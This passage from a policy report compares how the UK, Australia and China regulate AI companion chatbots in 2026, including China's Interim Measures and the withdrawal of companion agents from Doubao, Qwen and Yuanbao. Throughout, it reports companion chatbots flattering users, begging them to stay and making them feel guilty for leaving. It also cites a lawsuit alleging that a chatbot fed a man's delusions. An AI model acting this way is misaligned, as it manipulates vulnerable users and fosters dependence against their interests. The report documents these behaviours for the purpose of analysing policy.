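The other investigation concerned X and its chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images, including child sexual abuse material. Ofcom could open this case because Grok is built into a social network. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) pointed out that a standalone chatbot app that did the same thing might have been outside Ofcom's powers. Grok isn't mainly a companion, but the scandal persuaded ministers to act on this gap in the law, which lawyers had been describing for more than a year.

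### Two new powers for ministers

The UK government announced in February 2026 that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill to make chatbot providers protect users from illegal content. The House of Lords went further on 18 March, voting to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

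Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to cover any internet service capable of generating AI content. The Online Safety Act could then cover a companion AI whether or not it has other users, searches the web or makes pornography. But ministers can use the power only against illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit or assist serious crimes. They can't use it to change the Online Safety Act's definition of harm.

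Limiting the new power to illegal content leaves out most of what worries people about companions, such as characters that beg users to stay. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the power also excludes chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm. This may overstate the exclusion, because intentionally encouraging a suicide is already a crime in England and Wales. However, a chatbot has no intentions, so the regulations would need to specify whose state of mind counts.

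The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, passed at about the same time, contains a more useful power for dealing with dependence. It lets ministers require online services to block children under a chosen age from the whole service or from particular features, and ministers could also impose time limits and curfews. The power applies even if the content is legal, but it protects only children.

### The government's plans for companions

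A UK public consultation from March to May 2026 drew more than 116,000 responses. On 15 June the government announced that "romantic companion" chatbots, which it described as designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play, would have to enforce a minimum age of 18. Other chatbots would have to restrict similar intimate functions for minors. The government expected to bring its measures to Parliament before Christmas and have protections in force in spring 2027, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). A month later the government added mandatory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

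The age limit is easier to defend than a ban on all companions for minors, because few people think a 13-year-old should have a sexual relationship with a chatbot. But critics cited by the law firm CMS object that a rule aimed at sexual or romantic products doesn't cover general companion apps that can foster dependence. In a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues, who study young people's mental health, called the limit reasonable but said it "addresses only a narrow slice of the risks". The study of Reddit posts described earlier gives their objection some support.

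If the character that greets the 15-year-old with "I missed you" were a friend, the British plan would probably have no effect on it. New York's second law would forbid the greeting. The closest British equivalent is a set of product standards from the Department for Education, which CMS also describes. The standards apply to AI supplied to schools, not to apps that pupils use at home. Under them, developers should not imply that the AI has emotions or try to build personal relationships with pupils, and should avoid phrases such as "No one else will understand".

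As of early December 2026, the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots still seemed unchanged. In *The Online Safety Act*, an October briefing for the House of Commons Library, Woodhouse (2026) describes the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. Ministers must report to Parliament by 31 December on their progress towards regulations on illegal AI content, unless they have already laid draft regulations. Until Parliament approves regulations, Ofcom must use the 2023 definitions.

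### How the two countries compare

Australia acted faster than the United Kingdom. Its rules for companions took effect six months after the Commissioner registered the codes, and about a year before the British age limit is due. Inman Grant could use a category that already covered these products, whereas Ofcom first had to explain which chatbots the law covered and then wait for Parliament to deal with the rest. The drawback of Australia's faster approach is that the codes follow the existing classification of adult material, so they treat a companion as a possible source of pornography or dangerous instructions and contain little about the user's relationship with it.

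Both countries' rules protect children from harmful content much better than they protect anyone from emotional dependence. The UK's planned breaks for under-18s and Australia's proposed ban on emotional intimacy would start to address dependence. Only the Australian proposal might help dependent adults, and only if Parliament doesn't limit it to children.

Bringing chatbots under a content law also doesn't guarantee results. At a House of Lords hearing recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair said Ofcom had found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties began. The duties might need more time to work, or exposure might have risen without them. But if they have achieved little on social media, where researchers can see many of the posts, there is no obvious reason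 to expect them to achieve more in private chats.

The regulators differ most in what they can find out. With one set of notices, eSafety learned within five months how many safety staff four companies had, which models they checked and whether they trained on users' chats. The American FTC sent information orders a month before eSafety's notices and still seems to have published no findings. But eSafety's published questions did not cover how long children talked to their characters, what share of those children the companies considered dependent, or how use changed when a character pleaded with someone to stay. eSafety could ask about all of these in a future notice.

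Ofcom can also demand information, but its powers serve the duties in the Act, so it has a weak legal basis for demanding information about a closed companion that has no duties. It has relied more on research with the public. In November 2026 it published a discussion paper on companions, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), and new survey results. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, and that both groups use them for companionship. Surveys like this can show how common such use is, but not what the companies' records contain.

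The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may give Ofcom access to some of those records after a child's death. Section 247 will require coroners in England and Wales to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of a child's death, unless they have no duty to investigate it or the child's internet use is clearly irrelevant. Ofcom can then order online services to preserve information about how the child used them. Families in the United States have had to sue to obtain such evidence. The main duty on coroners had not come into force when the Act was passed. Whether an order could cover a closed companion probably depends on the same definitions that exclude it today.

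## How China wrote its rules on human-like AI services

China wrote separate national rules for companion chatbots, the Interim Measures, while Australia and the United Kingdom covered them under laws about online content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It issued the final text less than four months after the draft, on 10 April, jointly with four other government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security. The Measures took effect on 15 July.

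### American cases in the Chinese debate

Li Qiangzhi, a deputy director at a research institute of the government's China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, wrote an official commentary to accompany the draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises it. To illustrate the risks of these services, Li cited Italy's action against Replika and the lawsuits that blamed Character.AI for suicidal behaviour among teenagers. Li also pointed to the California and New York laws, the EU's AI Act and the FTC's inquiry.

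Some of these references are imprecise. Li described FTC investigations into companies including Replika, but Replika's maker did not receive any of the FTC's seven orders. Li also said the AI Act imposes stringent obligations on emotional companions, but it mostly does not. If the summary is accurate, Li used foreign cases to show that the danger was real, probably not as models to copy.

In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026), Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, see a stronger connection. They report that the Character.AI case is frequently cited in Chinese policy discussions. They say this attention led a standards body to include dependence on human-like AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an influential catalogue of risks published in September 2025. California's governor signed SB 243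 a month later, so the framework cannot have followed that law, though the drafters of the Measures could have.

The draft and SB 243 both require a notice that the user is talking to an AI, a referral to help when someone mentions suicide, and a reminder after long use (two hours in China, three in California). Singer and Sheehan think the similarity might not be a coincidence, because China's AI policy community follows American regulation closely and often adapts parts of it. No public drafting record shows whether SB 243 influenced the draft.

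Chinese state media had also reported on American AI companions before the draft. In August 2025, *China Daily* published *AI 'waifus' pose grave emotional risks* (Lin and Cao, 2025), a commentary about an anime character that xAI had added to its assistant Grok. A month later, *Rise of AI Companions Raises Concerns* (Gong, 2025), in *Science and Technology Daily*, covered Common Sense Media's survey of American teenagers.

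Chinese scholars then used the American laws to criticise or defend China's. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin of Xiamen University begin with the Character.AI case and a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a man's paranoid delusions before he killed his mother and himself. They want China to define its terms more precisely and suggest exclusions modelled on California's, such as one for game characters that cannot discuss self-harm.

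Xin Yanyan of Fudan University in Shanghai is more critical of the American approach. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), Xin argues that the first New York and California laws treat a chatbot as a neutral tool, leave the relationship to the user's judgement and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese draft assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product. New York's second law, which forbids chatbots to flatter children, has since narrowed the difference.

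Officials and advisers therefore knew the American cases well, and Li used them publicly to justify the draft. There is much less evidence that they took any particular clause from an American law.

### Causes inside China

Chinese regulators already had measures against addiction that they could apply to chatbots. Since 2021, China has allowed online games to admit children for only one hour a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Singer and Sheehan also mention the ban on phones during school and the "minor mode" that mobile internet providers must offer parents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI included a call to prevent addiction, but without details or enforcement. Given this history, the CAC could easily have written a two-hour reminder without knowing about California's.

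Chinese companion apps had also caused trouble. MiniMax removed Glow, an early companion app, from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Glow's product manager said that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the characters they created. In June 2025 the CAC's Shanghai branch summoned the operator of the app Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors. Citing the state broadcaster CCTV, 董 and 汪 write that AI chat apps including Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist.

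Singer and Sheehan write that China had seen no incidents as highly publicised as the American deaths. That may be right, but the report about the girl came three months before Framework 2.0 and six months before the draft. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (贾 and 龙, 2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, says regulation had been sped up by extreme incidents reported in the media, a description that fits both American and Chinese incidents.

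Shanghai prosecutors went further in the case of Alien Chat, a companion app whose characters exchanged sexual messages with users. In September 2025 a district court sentenced two of its developers to prison for producing obscene material for profit, and they appealed. Chinese criminal law thus already covered some of what a chatbot writes, but it offered no way to deal with a character that never mentions sex but begs the user to stay. 董 and 汪 do not cite the case among the incidents that made new rules necessary.

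A 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces gave officials another reason for concern. Just Security, an American forum on law and policy, reports that more than 20% tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and a similar share preferred chatting only with AI to chatting with real people. The first figure could include pupils who use chatbots to do their homework, so only the second bears directly on companions. No public evidence shows that the drafters relied on the survey.

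Concern about older people played a larger part in the Chinese debate than in the American one. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half of them are "empty-nesters", whose children have left home. Asia Times describes a 75-year-old man who asked his wife for a divorce because he had become attached to an AI-generated avatar, and says his case was among those that prompted the government to act. The draft had a separate article on elderly users, whereas the American state laws have separate protections only for minors.

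The government also wanted companion apps to succeed. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster development of companion AI as part of its "AI+" plan, a call quoted in Li's commentary. CGTN (2026) reported that when the CAC issued the final Measures, one of its officials spoke of AI's benefits in education and elderly care as well as its risks to mental health. The government's support for the technology helps explain why the final text is milder than the draft in several places.

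Political control was another motive. The Measures' list of banned content begins with threats to national security, subversion of the state and violations of "socialist core values". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China, notes that companions gather intimate information and influence people over months or years, which creates openings to shape their ideology. A government that censors social media was unlikely to leave millions of private conversations unregulated. But such bans are standard in Chinese internet rules, and imposing them would not have required a regulation about emotional dependence.

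### What changed between the draft and the final text

Geopolitechs published an English translation of the draft, and a Japanese law firm translated the final text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The main differences are these:

| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Continuing emotional interaction, with listed exclusions |
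| Stated intention of suicide or self-harm | A human operator takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help |
| Emergency contact or guardian's details at registration | Minors and elderly users | All users |
| Minors | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives; parental consent for other services under 14 |
| Elderly users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
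| Training models on chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
| Pop-up notice that the chatbot is an AI | At first use, at each new login and at signs of dependence | At signs of dependence |
| Reminder after two hours | To pause | To watch the time |
| Easy exit | Emotional companionship services | All covered services |
| Fines set by the Measures | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

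The draft covered any service that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with users. Singer and Sheehan pointed out that nearly every public chatbot could fit this definition. The final text covers only services with continuing emotional interaction. It exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, but only if they involve no such interaction. A sixteen-year-old who tells a general-purpose chatbot about her day every night may therefore be using a covered service, even if its maker calls it a work assistant.

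The draft would have required companies to have staff ready to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly spoke of suicide. That would have been expensive for an app with millions of users. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum pointed out that it might also have done harm, because a stranger would suddenly have appeared in a conversation the user thought was private. The final text lets the company choose how to intervene, but it must still contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly. Every user now has to provide these contact details, so the duty applies to healthy adults as well as children and the elderly.

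Under the draft, minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use any emotional companionship service. The final Measures forbid companies to provide minors with virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships, even with a parent's consent. For other companions, they require parental consent only below age 14, so a 15-year-old can use one without asking a parent.

The CAC also dropped a clause that would have let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs had objected to the clause, giving the example of a 16-year-old who confides in a virtual companion for years before a parent emails the company and has the whole history erased. The final text lets users themselves copy or delete their chats.

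The change for elderly users entirely favoured the industry. The draft would have barred companies from offering a widow a character that spoke like her late husband or her absent son. The final text allows this and encourages companies to expand companionship for the elderly. Companies must give older users guidance, show risk warnings prominently and answer requests for help. Such a character might comfort a lonely person, but someone could also use it to gain her trust and take her savings. The Measures address that danger only through general duties, such as not manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests and intervening when someone faces a serious financial loss.

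Of the draft's rules, the one on training data could have hurt companies most. Nearly all consumer AI products in China train on users' chats unless the user opts out. The draft would have required companies to get separate consent, requested specifically for training, and Geopolitechs expected this to make the data almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February that the CAC would soften or remove the rule.

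The CAC softened the requirement for separate consent to train on users' chats by limiting it to chats that contain sensitive personal information. A company can now train on a user's opinion of a film without separate consent, but not on her account of a medical diagnosis. Chinese privacy law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive. For older users, the company has to separate sensitive information from the rest, and conversations often mix the two.

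Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* concludes that the final version tightens the limits on high-risk uses while leaving room for innovation. This fits the ban on virtual partners for minors well but the article on elderly users poorly, because the CAC removed that article's strictest limit without replacing it.

### What a provider has to do

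The Measures forbid companies to make it a goal of their services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also forbid excessive flattery or compliance that makes users dependent and damages their real relationships. As worded, this second ban seems to require an authority to show that the chatbot excessively flattered or complied with the user, that the user became dependent and that the user's relationships suffered. As in the research, it would be hard to prove that the chatbot caused the dependence and the damage to relationships.

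In the earlier example, a 15-year-old's character greets her with "I missed you". If the character is her virtual boyfriend, China's rules bar the company from offering it to her. If it is only a friend, the greeting is probably lawful, because one affectionate sentence does not meet the test for excessive flattery. The outcome depends largely on how broadly officials read the phrase about similar intimate relationships, which might include a devoted best friend. New York's second law avoids that uncertainty for minors by banning the greeting whatever role the character plays.

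Companies must tell all users that they are dealing with an AI. When a company finds signs of excessive dependence in a user, it must remind that user with a pop-up or in another prominent form. The Measures do not define dependence, although estimates of how common it is vary greatly with the definition.

After every two hours of continuous use, the company must also remind the user to watch the time. In City-Yuwa's translation this applies to everyone, though Sixth Tone describes it as applying only to users who seem overly reliant. The average user of Maoxiang would see no reminders, while someone who chatted for seven hours without a pause would see three, compared with two in New York.

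The exit rule addresses the manipulative replies that researchers found popular apps give when users say goodbye. When a user asks to leave through a button, a voice command or a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. If a romantic chatbot begged a 40-year-old man to stay each time he said goodnight, a European authority would have to prove significant harm or undue influence, while a Chinese authority would only have to show that he asked to leave and the chatbot kept talking. The company's best defence would be that "goodnight" is ordinary conversation and not a keyword for leaving, but the CAC could settle that with a short list of phrases.

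Xin cited foreign research on such replies as a reason for concern in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), an August interview about the Measures. Xin said that chatbots may make users feel guilty when they try to end a conversation. The interview came after the rules took effect, so it does not show that the drafters had used the research.

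The crisis duty has two levels. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the person to seek help. If the user is clearly in danger of suicide or self-harm, or faces a serious financial loss, the company must intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact. This goes beyond the hotline referral in most American laws and could save someone who would never have called a hotline. But it could put a 17-year-old at greater risk if she is afraid of her guardian. California's second law requires companies to notify a parent only where that is safe for the child. The Chinese rules require companies to protect privacy but have no such exception.

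Companies must provide a special mode for minors, with reality reminders and time limits. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see a summary of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending. Companies must also take effective measures to identify minors, switch them to this mode and give anyone they have misjudged a way to appeal.

A company must carry out a safety assessment before it launches a companion service or adds companion features, and again if new technology changes the service substantially. It must also carry one out when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Maoxiang has many times that number of monthly active users. The company sends its report to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews such reports every year and can inspect the company on site.

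The report has to include the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. American and Australian regulators have had to send special legal demands to get this kind of information. Chinese officials will receive it routinely, though only in the form the company chooses to present it. The Measures do not require anyone to publish it, so researchers outside the government may learn nothing from it.

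App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings, and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This is a powerful way to enforce them, because a new app can hardly reach Chinese users without the stores. The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum, for violations that harm someone's life or health, at about US$30,000. At Maoxiang's price of 25 yuan a month, 8,000 subscribers would cover that in one month. An order to stop the service is a much greater threat to a large company. The authorities can issue one if the company refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious.

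These duties apply only to services for the public in mainland China. MiniMax therefore has to follow them for Xingye but not for Talkie, its version for users abroad, which did badly in the farewell tests. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably do not cover foreign companies that serve Chinese users from abroad because, unlike the 2023 rules on generative AI, they do not mention such companies.

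董 and 汪 identify two further gaps. The Measures do not distinguish the company that runs a companion app from the company that supplies its language model, although the supplier may not know what others build with it. The Measures also base special protection on age alone, so an adult with a serious mental illness gets the same protection as any other adult. 董 and 汪 propose a risk questionnaire before people use the most immersive features, like the suitability checks banks run on investors. This could help some vulnerable adults, but the company would then hold a record of their mental health, and people who badly wanted the companion could give false answers.

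### When a conversation counts as emotional

Neither the draft nor the final text explains how to recognise emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and a member of TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, proposed a test while the CAC was revising the draft. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, a dialogue counts as emotional if it meets at least two of three criteria:

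1. The system has an emotion recognition function, and it is switched on.
2. The result of that recognition affects the system's replies.
3. The model replies in a "structured empathetic style".

Suppose a woman asks a general-purpose chatbot to soften an email to her landlord and mentions that she has been crying all evening. Before rewriting the email, the chatbot tells her that this sounds exhausting, that anyone would be upset and that they can sort it out together. The reply presumably meets the third criterion, because it names her feeling, accepts it and offers support.

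The other two criteria depend on software she cannot see. Suppose the company runs a separate program that labels her message as sad and passes the label to the language model, which adjusts its tone. The dialogue then meets all three criteria. Now suppose the woman reads the same words, but the model has only learned from its training text to answer sad messages kindly. The company could say that it has no emotion recognition function, and the dialogue would then meet only one criterion and fall outside the rules.

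If an inspector counted any response to sadness as recognising emotion, almost every modern chatbot would meet the first two criteria. Under a narrower reading, a work assistant that detects suicidal messages and replies with a hotline number would still meet two criteria, because it recognises emotion and changes its reply. It would do so without any empathetic style, and its maker could escape the rules by switching off the detection. To avoid rewarding makers for doing so, the test would need an exception for crisis detection. Hong's proposal discusses pitfalls at length and may already address this one.

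The final text added a requirement that the emotional interaction be continuing, which the test does not cover. 董 and 汪 suggest looking at the relationship instead of the software. They would ask whether the exchanges continue over time, whether the system adapts to that particular user, whether its replies go beyond a task into comfort or companionship, and whether the main purpose of the service is to build a relationship. A service does not need to show all four signs.

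Under this approach, the woman's email would probably fall outside the rules because it is a single request with a practical purpose. The sixteen-year-old who confides in her chatbot every night would probably fall inside them, since her conversations show at least the first three signs. An official could judge both cases from the chat history without examining the code, though someone would have to read a lot of private conversation.

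A technical standard could settle the question. Singer and Sheehan reported in February 2026 that TC260 had called for submissions for a standard to accompany the Measures. The committee issued its detailed instructions for the 2023 rules on generative AI several months after the regulation. The regulation on labelling AI-generated content and its standard took effect on the same day in September 2025, which Chinese policy experts celebrated as a breakthrough.

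The CAC did not do the same for companions. The Measures provide for work on standards, but no finished standard defining emotional interaction seems to have been published by early December 2026. When the rules took effect in July, each company had to decide for itself whether they covered a sympathetic assistant, and officials who disagreed could order the company to suspend the service.

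## What happened in China when the rules took effect

On the evening of 15 July 2026, the day the Interim Measures took effect, ByteDance removed custom characters from Doubao, China's most popular chatbot. Alibaba removed the same feature from its assistant, Qwen, later that night, and Tencent had already removed it from its assistant, Yuanbao. The Measures still allow companions for adults, so all three companies went further than the rules required.

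### What the companies switched off

The companies call these characters agents. A user could create one by describing a personality and choosing a voice, or pick one made by the company or another user. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026), a Bloomberg report, lists virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and copies of pop idols among the most popular choices. Other agents were tools, such as Doubao's English tutor, Owen, which more than 20 million people had used, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

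The timetable below comes from the Guangzhou newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily and from Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*.

| Assistant | Notice to users | Announced closure | Chat histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | Mid-June | 30 June | Hidden after closure, then cleared |
| Qwen | 4 July | 10 July for humanlike and user-made agents, 15 July for the rest | No access after closure |
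| Doubao | 3 July | 15 July | Available to view and save until 15 October |

NetEase also closed Miaoshi, a dedicated companion app, on 14 July. It called this a normal business adjustment, Southern Metropolis Daily reported.

Doubao and Qwen removed all their agents but kept their general assistants. The removed agents included tutors and work tools, which the Measures exempt if they avoid continuing emotional interaction. Users who had confided in a Doubao character could still confide in the general assistant, but no longer in the character that had the context of their earlier conversations.

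Saving that history was difficult because Doubao offered no way to download everything at once. It suggested taking screenshots or exporting selected text instead. One user told the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper, that she expected to have to select tens of thousands of messages by hand. Selecting 30,000 messages at one second each would take more than eight hours. The Measures give users a right to copy their chats, but that right is of little use without a proper export tool.

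Sixth Tone wrote that Doubao users had three months to move their data to Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. The Economic Observer, however, reported that users could move some data but not the memory of past conversations.

### Grief, complaints and suspicion

Li Linlin, 24, cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story. They had exchanged about 700,000 words over two years, and she said she never got to say goodbye. Other users uninstalled the apps in protest, and some started a campaign urging people to call the authorities and the companies.

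The Economic Observer interviewed a student it calls Ruirui, who was about to start her final year of school. She has a leg condition, and other pupils had insulted her. She had talked for more than 200 days to an agent modelled on a singer she likes, and had told it never to look down on her. When she mentioned her leg, it described a trip abroad on which it would push her along at sunset, and didn't keep telling her to go to hospital. Ruirui found this comforting, though a good friend might also have asked whether she had seen a doctor.

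On 15 July, Beijing News found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer complaints site. Some had little to do with the closures. One customer bought an "AI girlfriend" membership that promised unlimited chat and then had to pay more to get it. Another, who claimed to be a minor, said an app had restricted a paid romantic character without notice.

Nobody has surveyed the users who lost their agents, so these accounts show that some people grieved but not how many. Journalists also tend to look for the most affected users. The founder of a companion app that closed in 2025 told the Economic Observer that most of its users, who were mainly outside China, had no deep attachment, and that many opened one character after another without writing anything.

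Some users suspect that the government wants people to have more children and sees AI partners as competition. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that the authorities ban any virtual app that keeps women too engaged to give birth. China does encourage births, but no public document connects that policy to the Measures. The theory also fits the rules badly, because they ban virtual partners for minors but let adults keep them, and a government trying to raise the birth rate would have had more reason to restrict adults.

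### Rebuilding a companion elsewhere

Users could copy a companion's written description and, with patience, its stored conversations, but not the language model behind it. The same description might therefore produce a noticeably different character in another app. The Associated Press reported that some users nevertheless uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to recreate their partners.

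Maoxiang uses Doubao's models, so a character recreated there might sound familiar, but it would not remember the user. One Doubao user told TMTPost that this was like raising a stranger from scratch. Another, interviewed by the Economic Observer, gave up on Maoxiang because of its advertisements and limits on free use. After 15 to 20 minutes, the app required the user to wait, watch an advertisement or pay for a subscription.

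Angry Doubao users gave Maoxiang one-star reviews, and a rumour spread that ByteDance had closed the agents to push people into its paid app. TMTPost contacted several people whose comments appeared in widely shared screenshots. Most said they had copied the claim, and TMTPost could not trace its source. ByteDance may gain paying customers from the move, but that does not prove this was its motive.

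Rival apps, including MiniMax's Xingye, tried to attract users with "one-click" migration tools and promises that they would never lose contact with their companions. Sixth Tone reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen to several other chatbots but gave no figures.

Companies are also pursuing companionship in other markets. An executive at a large technology company told the Economic Observer that consumer AI businesses should sell tools in China and companionship abroad. On 30 June, the robot maker UBTech announced humanlike companion robots priced from 119,800 to 990,000 yuan (about US$18,000 to US$146,000). UBTech told Southern Metropolis Daily that it treats the Measures as a minimum standard and offers adults "companionship" but not a romantic partner.

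### How the dedicated apps changed

MiniMax told the Economic Observer that it had prepared a compliance plan for the Measures but did not intend to make major changes to its business. Beijing Daily tested Xingye and other apps when the rules took effect. Xingye's mode for minors required a guardian's name, identity number and phone number, offered only a few agents and shut children out from 10 pm to 6 am.

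Xingye had changed less for adults. The newspaper tested dozens of agents and found that the notice identifying them as AI was in small grey text, barely visible against the background. After about ten exchanges with a new agent, a pop-up advertised new secrets in the agent's files, which cost 400 "diamonds", or four yuan, to read. The pop-up resembles the replies in the farewell experiments that hinted at something the user would miss, but it appeared mid-conversation, so the Measures' rule on letting users leave would not cover it.

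Other apps made larger changes:

- EVE became an adults-only service with compulsory identity checks.
- MoMood, which had suspended its service on 21 May, required adults to give their name, identity number and an emergency contact. It limited minors to English practice and educational agents for managing emotions.
- Zhumengdao began checking the identity of anyone who said they were an adult.

A child could get through some of these checks with a parent's identity card, and Beijing Daily found young users discussing how to do so. Some leading apps, which the newspaper did not name, still had no compulsory identity check. Because of the checks, companies also hold users' identity numbers alongside their intimate chats.

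Less is known about changes at Maoxiang. A user who creates agents there told TMTPost that the app blocks many words and keeps tightening its rules for creators. But the user said suggestive agents still attracted more conversations, so the app's algorithm promoted them more.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Most of the known enforcement came before the Measures took effect. In May, Southern Metropolis Daily reported that minors could skip the youth mode on several companion apps with one tap and that some characters made sexual suggestions. A district internet regulator in Hangzhou then had one of the apps, EchoMe, withdrawn for changes, and it had not returned by 21 July. In June, Shanghai's internet regulator said it had removed more than 14,000 agents in a wider campaign against the misuse of AI.

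On 20 July the CAC announced a campaign against, among other things, AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. Reporters had by then returned to 喵呜小手机, another of the apps they had tested in May. It had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one presented as a 16-year-old.

No fine under the Measures seems to have become public by early December 2026. Officials may be telling companies to make changes instead, as they did with EchoMe, or they may not have punished anyone yet. The CAC does not have to publish companies' safety assessments, so outsiders can't tell whether Maoxiang and Xingye have filed theirs.

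### Why large companies did more than the rules required

The highest fine in the Measures is 200,000 yuan, which would hardly matter to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. Doubao's notice to users cited only "product function adjustments", and neither Doubao nor Qwen answered the Economic Observer's questions. But an unnamed ByteDance employee told the newspaper that the Measures were the direct cause. The timing supports this, and *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, also mentions the suspensions. Why the companies went so far is less certain, since most of the explanations come from that employee and outside experts.

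One possible reason for the withdrawals is the cost of safety assessments. Someone who works on AI content safety told Southern Metropolis Daily that the companies withdrew their agents because they had not finished the new assessments. This could explain the timing, but not why ByteDance kept Maoxiang or MiniMax kept Xingye, since both apps are large enough to need an assessment. The companies that withdrew are also much larger than MiniMax, so they can afford an assessment if MiniMax can.

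Checking the agents themselves would have cost far more. Doubao already had more than eight million in 2024. At five minutes each, checking eight million would take about 670,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 300 people. ByteDance could probably afford that, but one check would not be enough, because an agent can change as people use it. The ByteDance employee said some users had drawn language-tutor agents into romantic relationships. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily that platforms could not easily check every agent for such changes and closed the feature to be safe.

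A second explanation is that companions put the rest of the app at risk, since the authorities can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The Economic Observer cites figures showing that Maoxiang had about 257,000 daily users in May. Doubao has more than 200 million, so suspending it would affect nearly 800 times as many people. It is unclear whether officials would suspend an entire assistant over its agents, but a company with this much to lose has good reason to avoid the risk. Managers may also have had the prison sentences in the Alien Chat case in mind.

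ByteDance had a regulatory reason to send Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. The lawyer He Qianggao told the Economic Observer that an assistant that also offers companions has to meet two sets of rules with one system of controls, and he called separation the cleanest solution. Maoxiang can have its own moderation and age checks, and Doubao could keep running if the authorities suspended Maoxiang. Alibaba and Tencent gave users no companion app to move to.

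The Measures may have hastened the separation, but ByteDance already had a financial reason for it. According to TMTPost, conversations with an ordinary assistant usually end after three to five exchanges, while those with a companion can run to a hundred or more and use much more computing power. Doubao provided these companion conversations free, while Maoxiang earns money from subscriptions and advertisements.

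The third explanation is uncertainty about what the rules cover. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that the phrase "continuing emotional interaction" was so vague that companies would rather suspend a service than risk a violation. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University said in Science and Technology Daily that agents' long-term memory and assigned roles can turn separate chats into a relationship. On 15 July an official at China's electronics standards institute told Economic Information Daily that supporting standards still had to be developed.

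The best evidence for this explanation is that companies removed even exempt tools. A company that knew exactly which products the rules covered could have kept its English tutors and closed only its virtual boyfriends. But uncertainty alone does not explain the withdrawals, because the companies kept their general assistants, which some people also use for comfort. They seem to have accepted legal uncertainty for their main product and dropped a feature they could do without.

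The risk to the main app therefore best explains which companies withdrew, and uncertainty helps explain why they removed so much. Neither explains the closure of Miaoshi well, because it was a separate app and clearly a companion. The cost of compliance may have mattered more in that case, or NetEase may have closed the app for ordinary business reasons, as the company said. Officials could also have privately pressed companies to withdraw, but there is no public evidence that they did.

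The companies' next moves could test these explanations. If Doubao and Qwen bring back their tutors and other tools once a standard defines emotional interaction, uncertainty was probably why they withdrew them. If companions return only in separate apps, protecting the assistants probably mattered more. In early July, neither Qwen nor Yuanbao would say whether its tools would return.

### Did dependence fall, or did users move?

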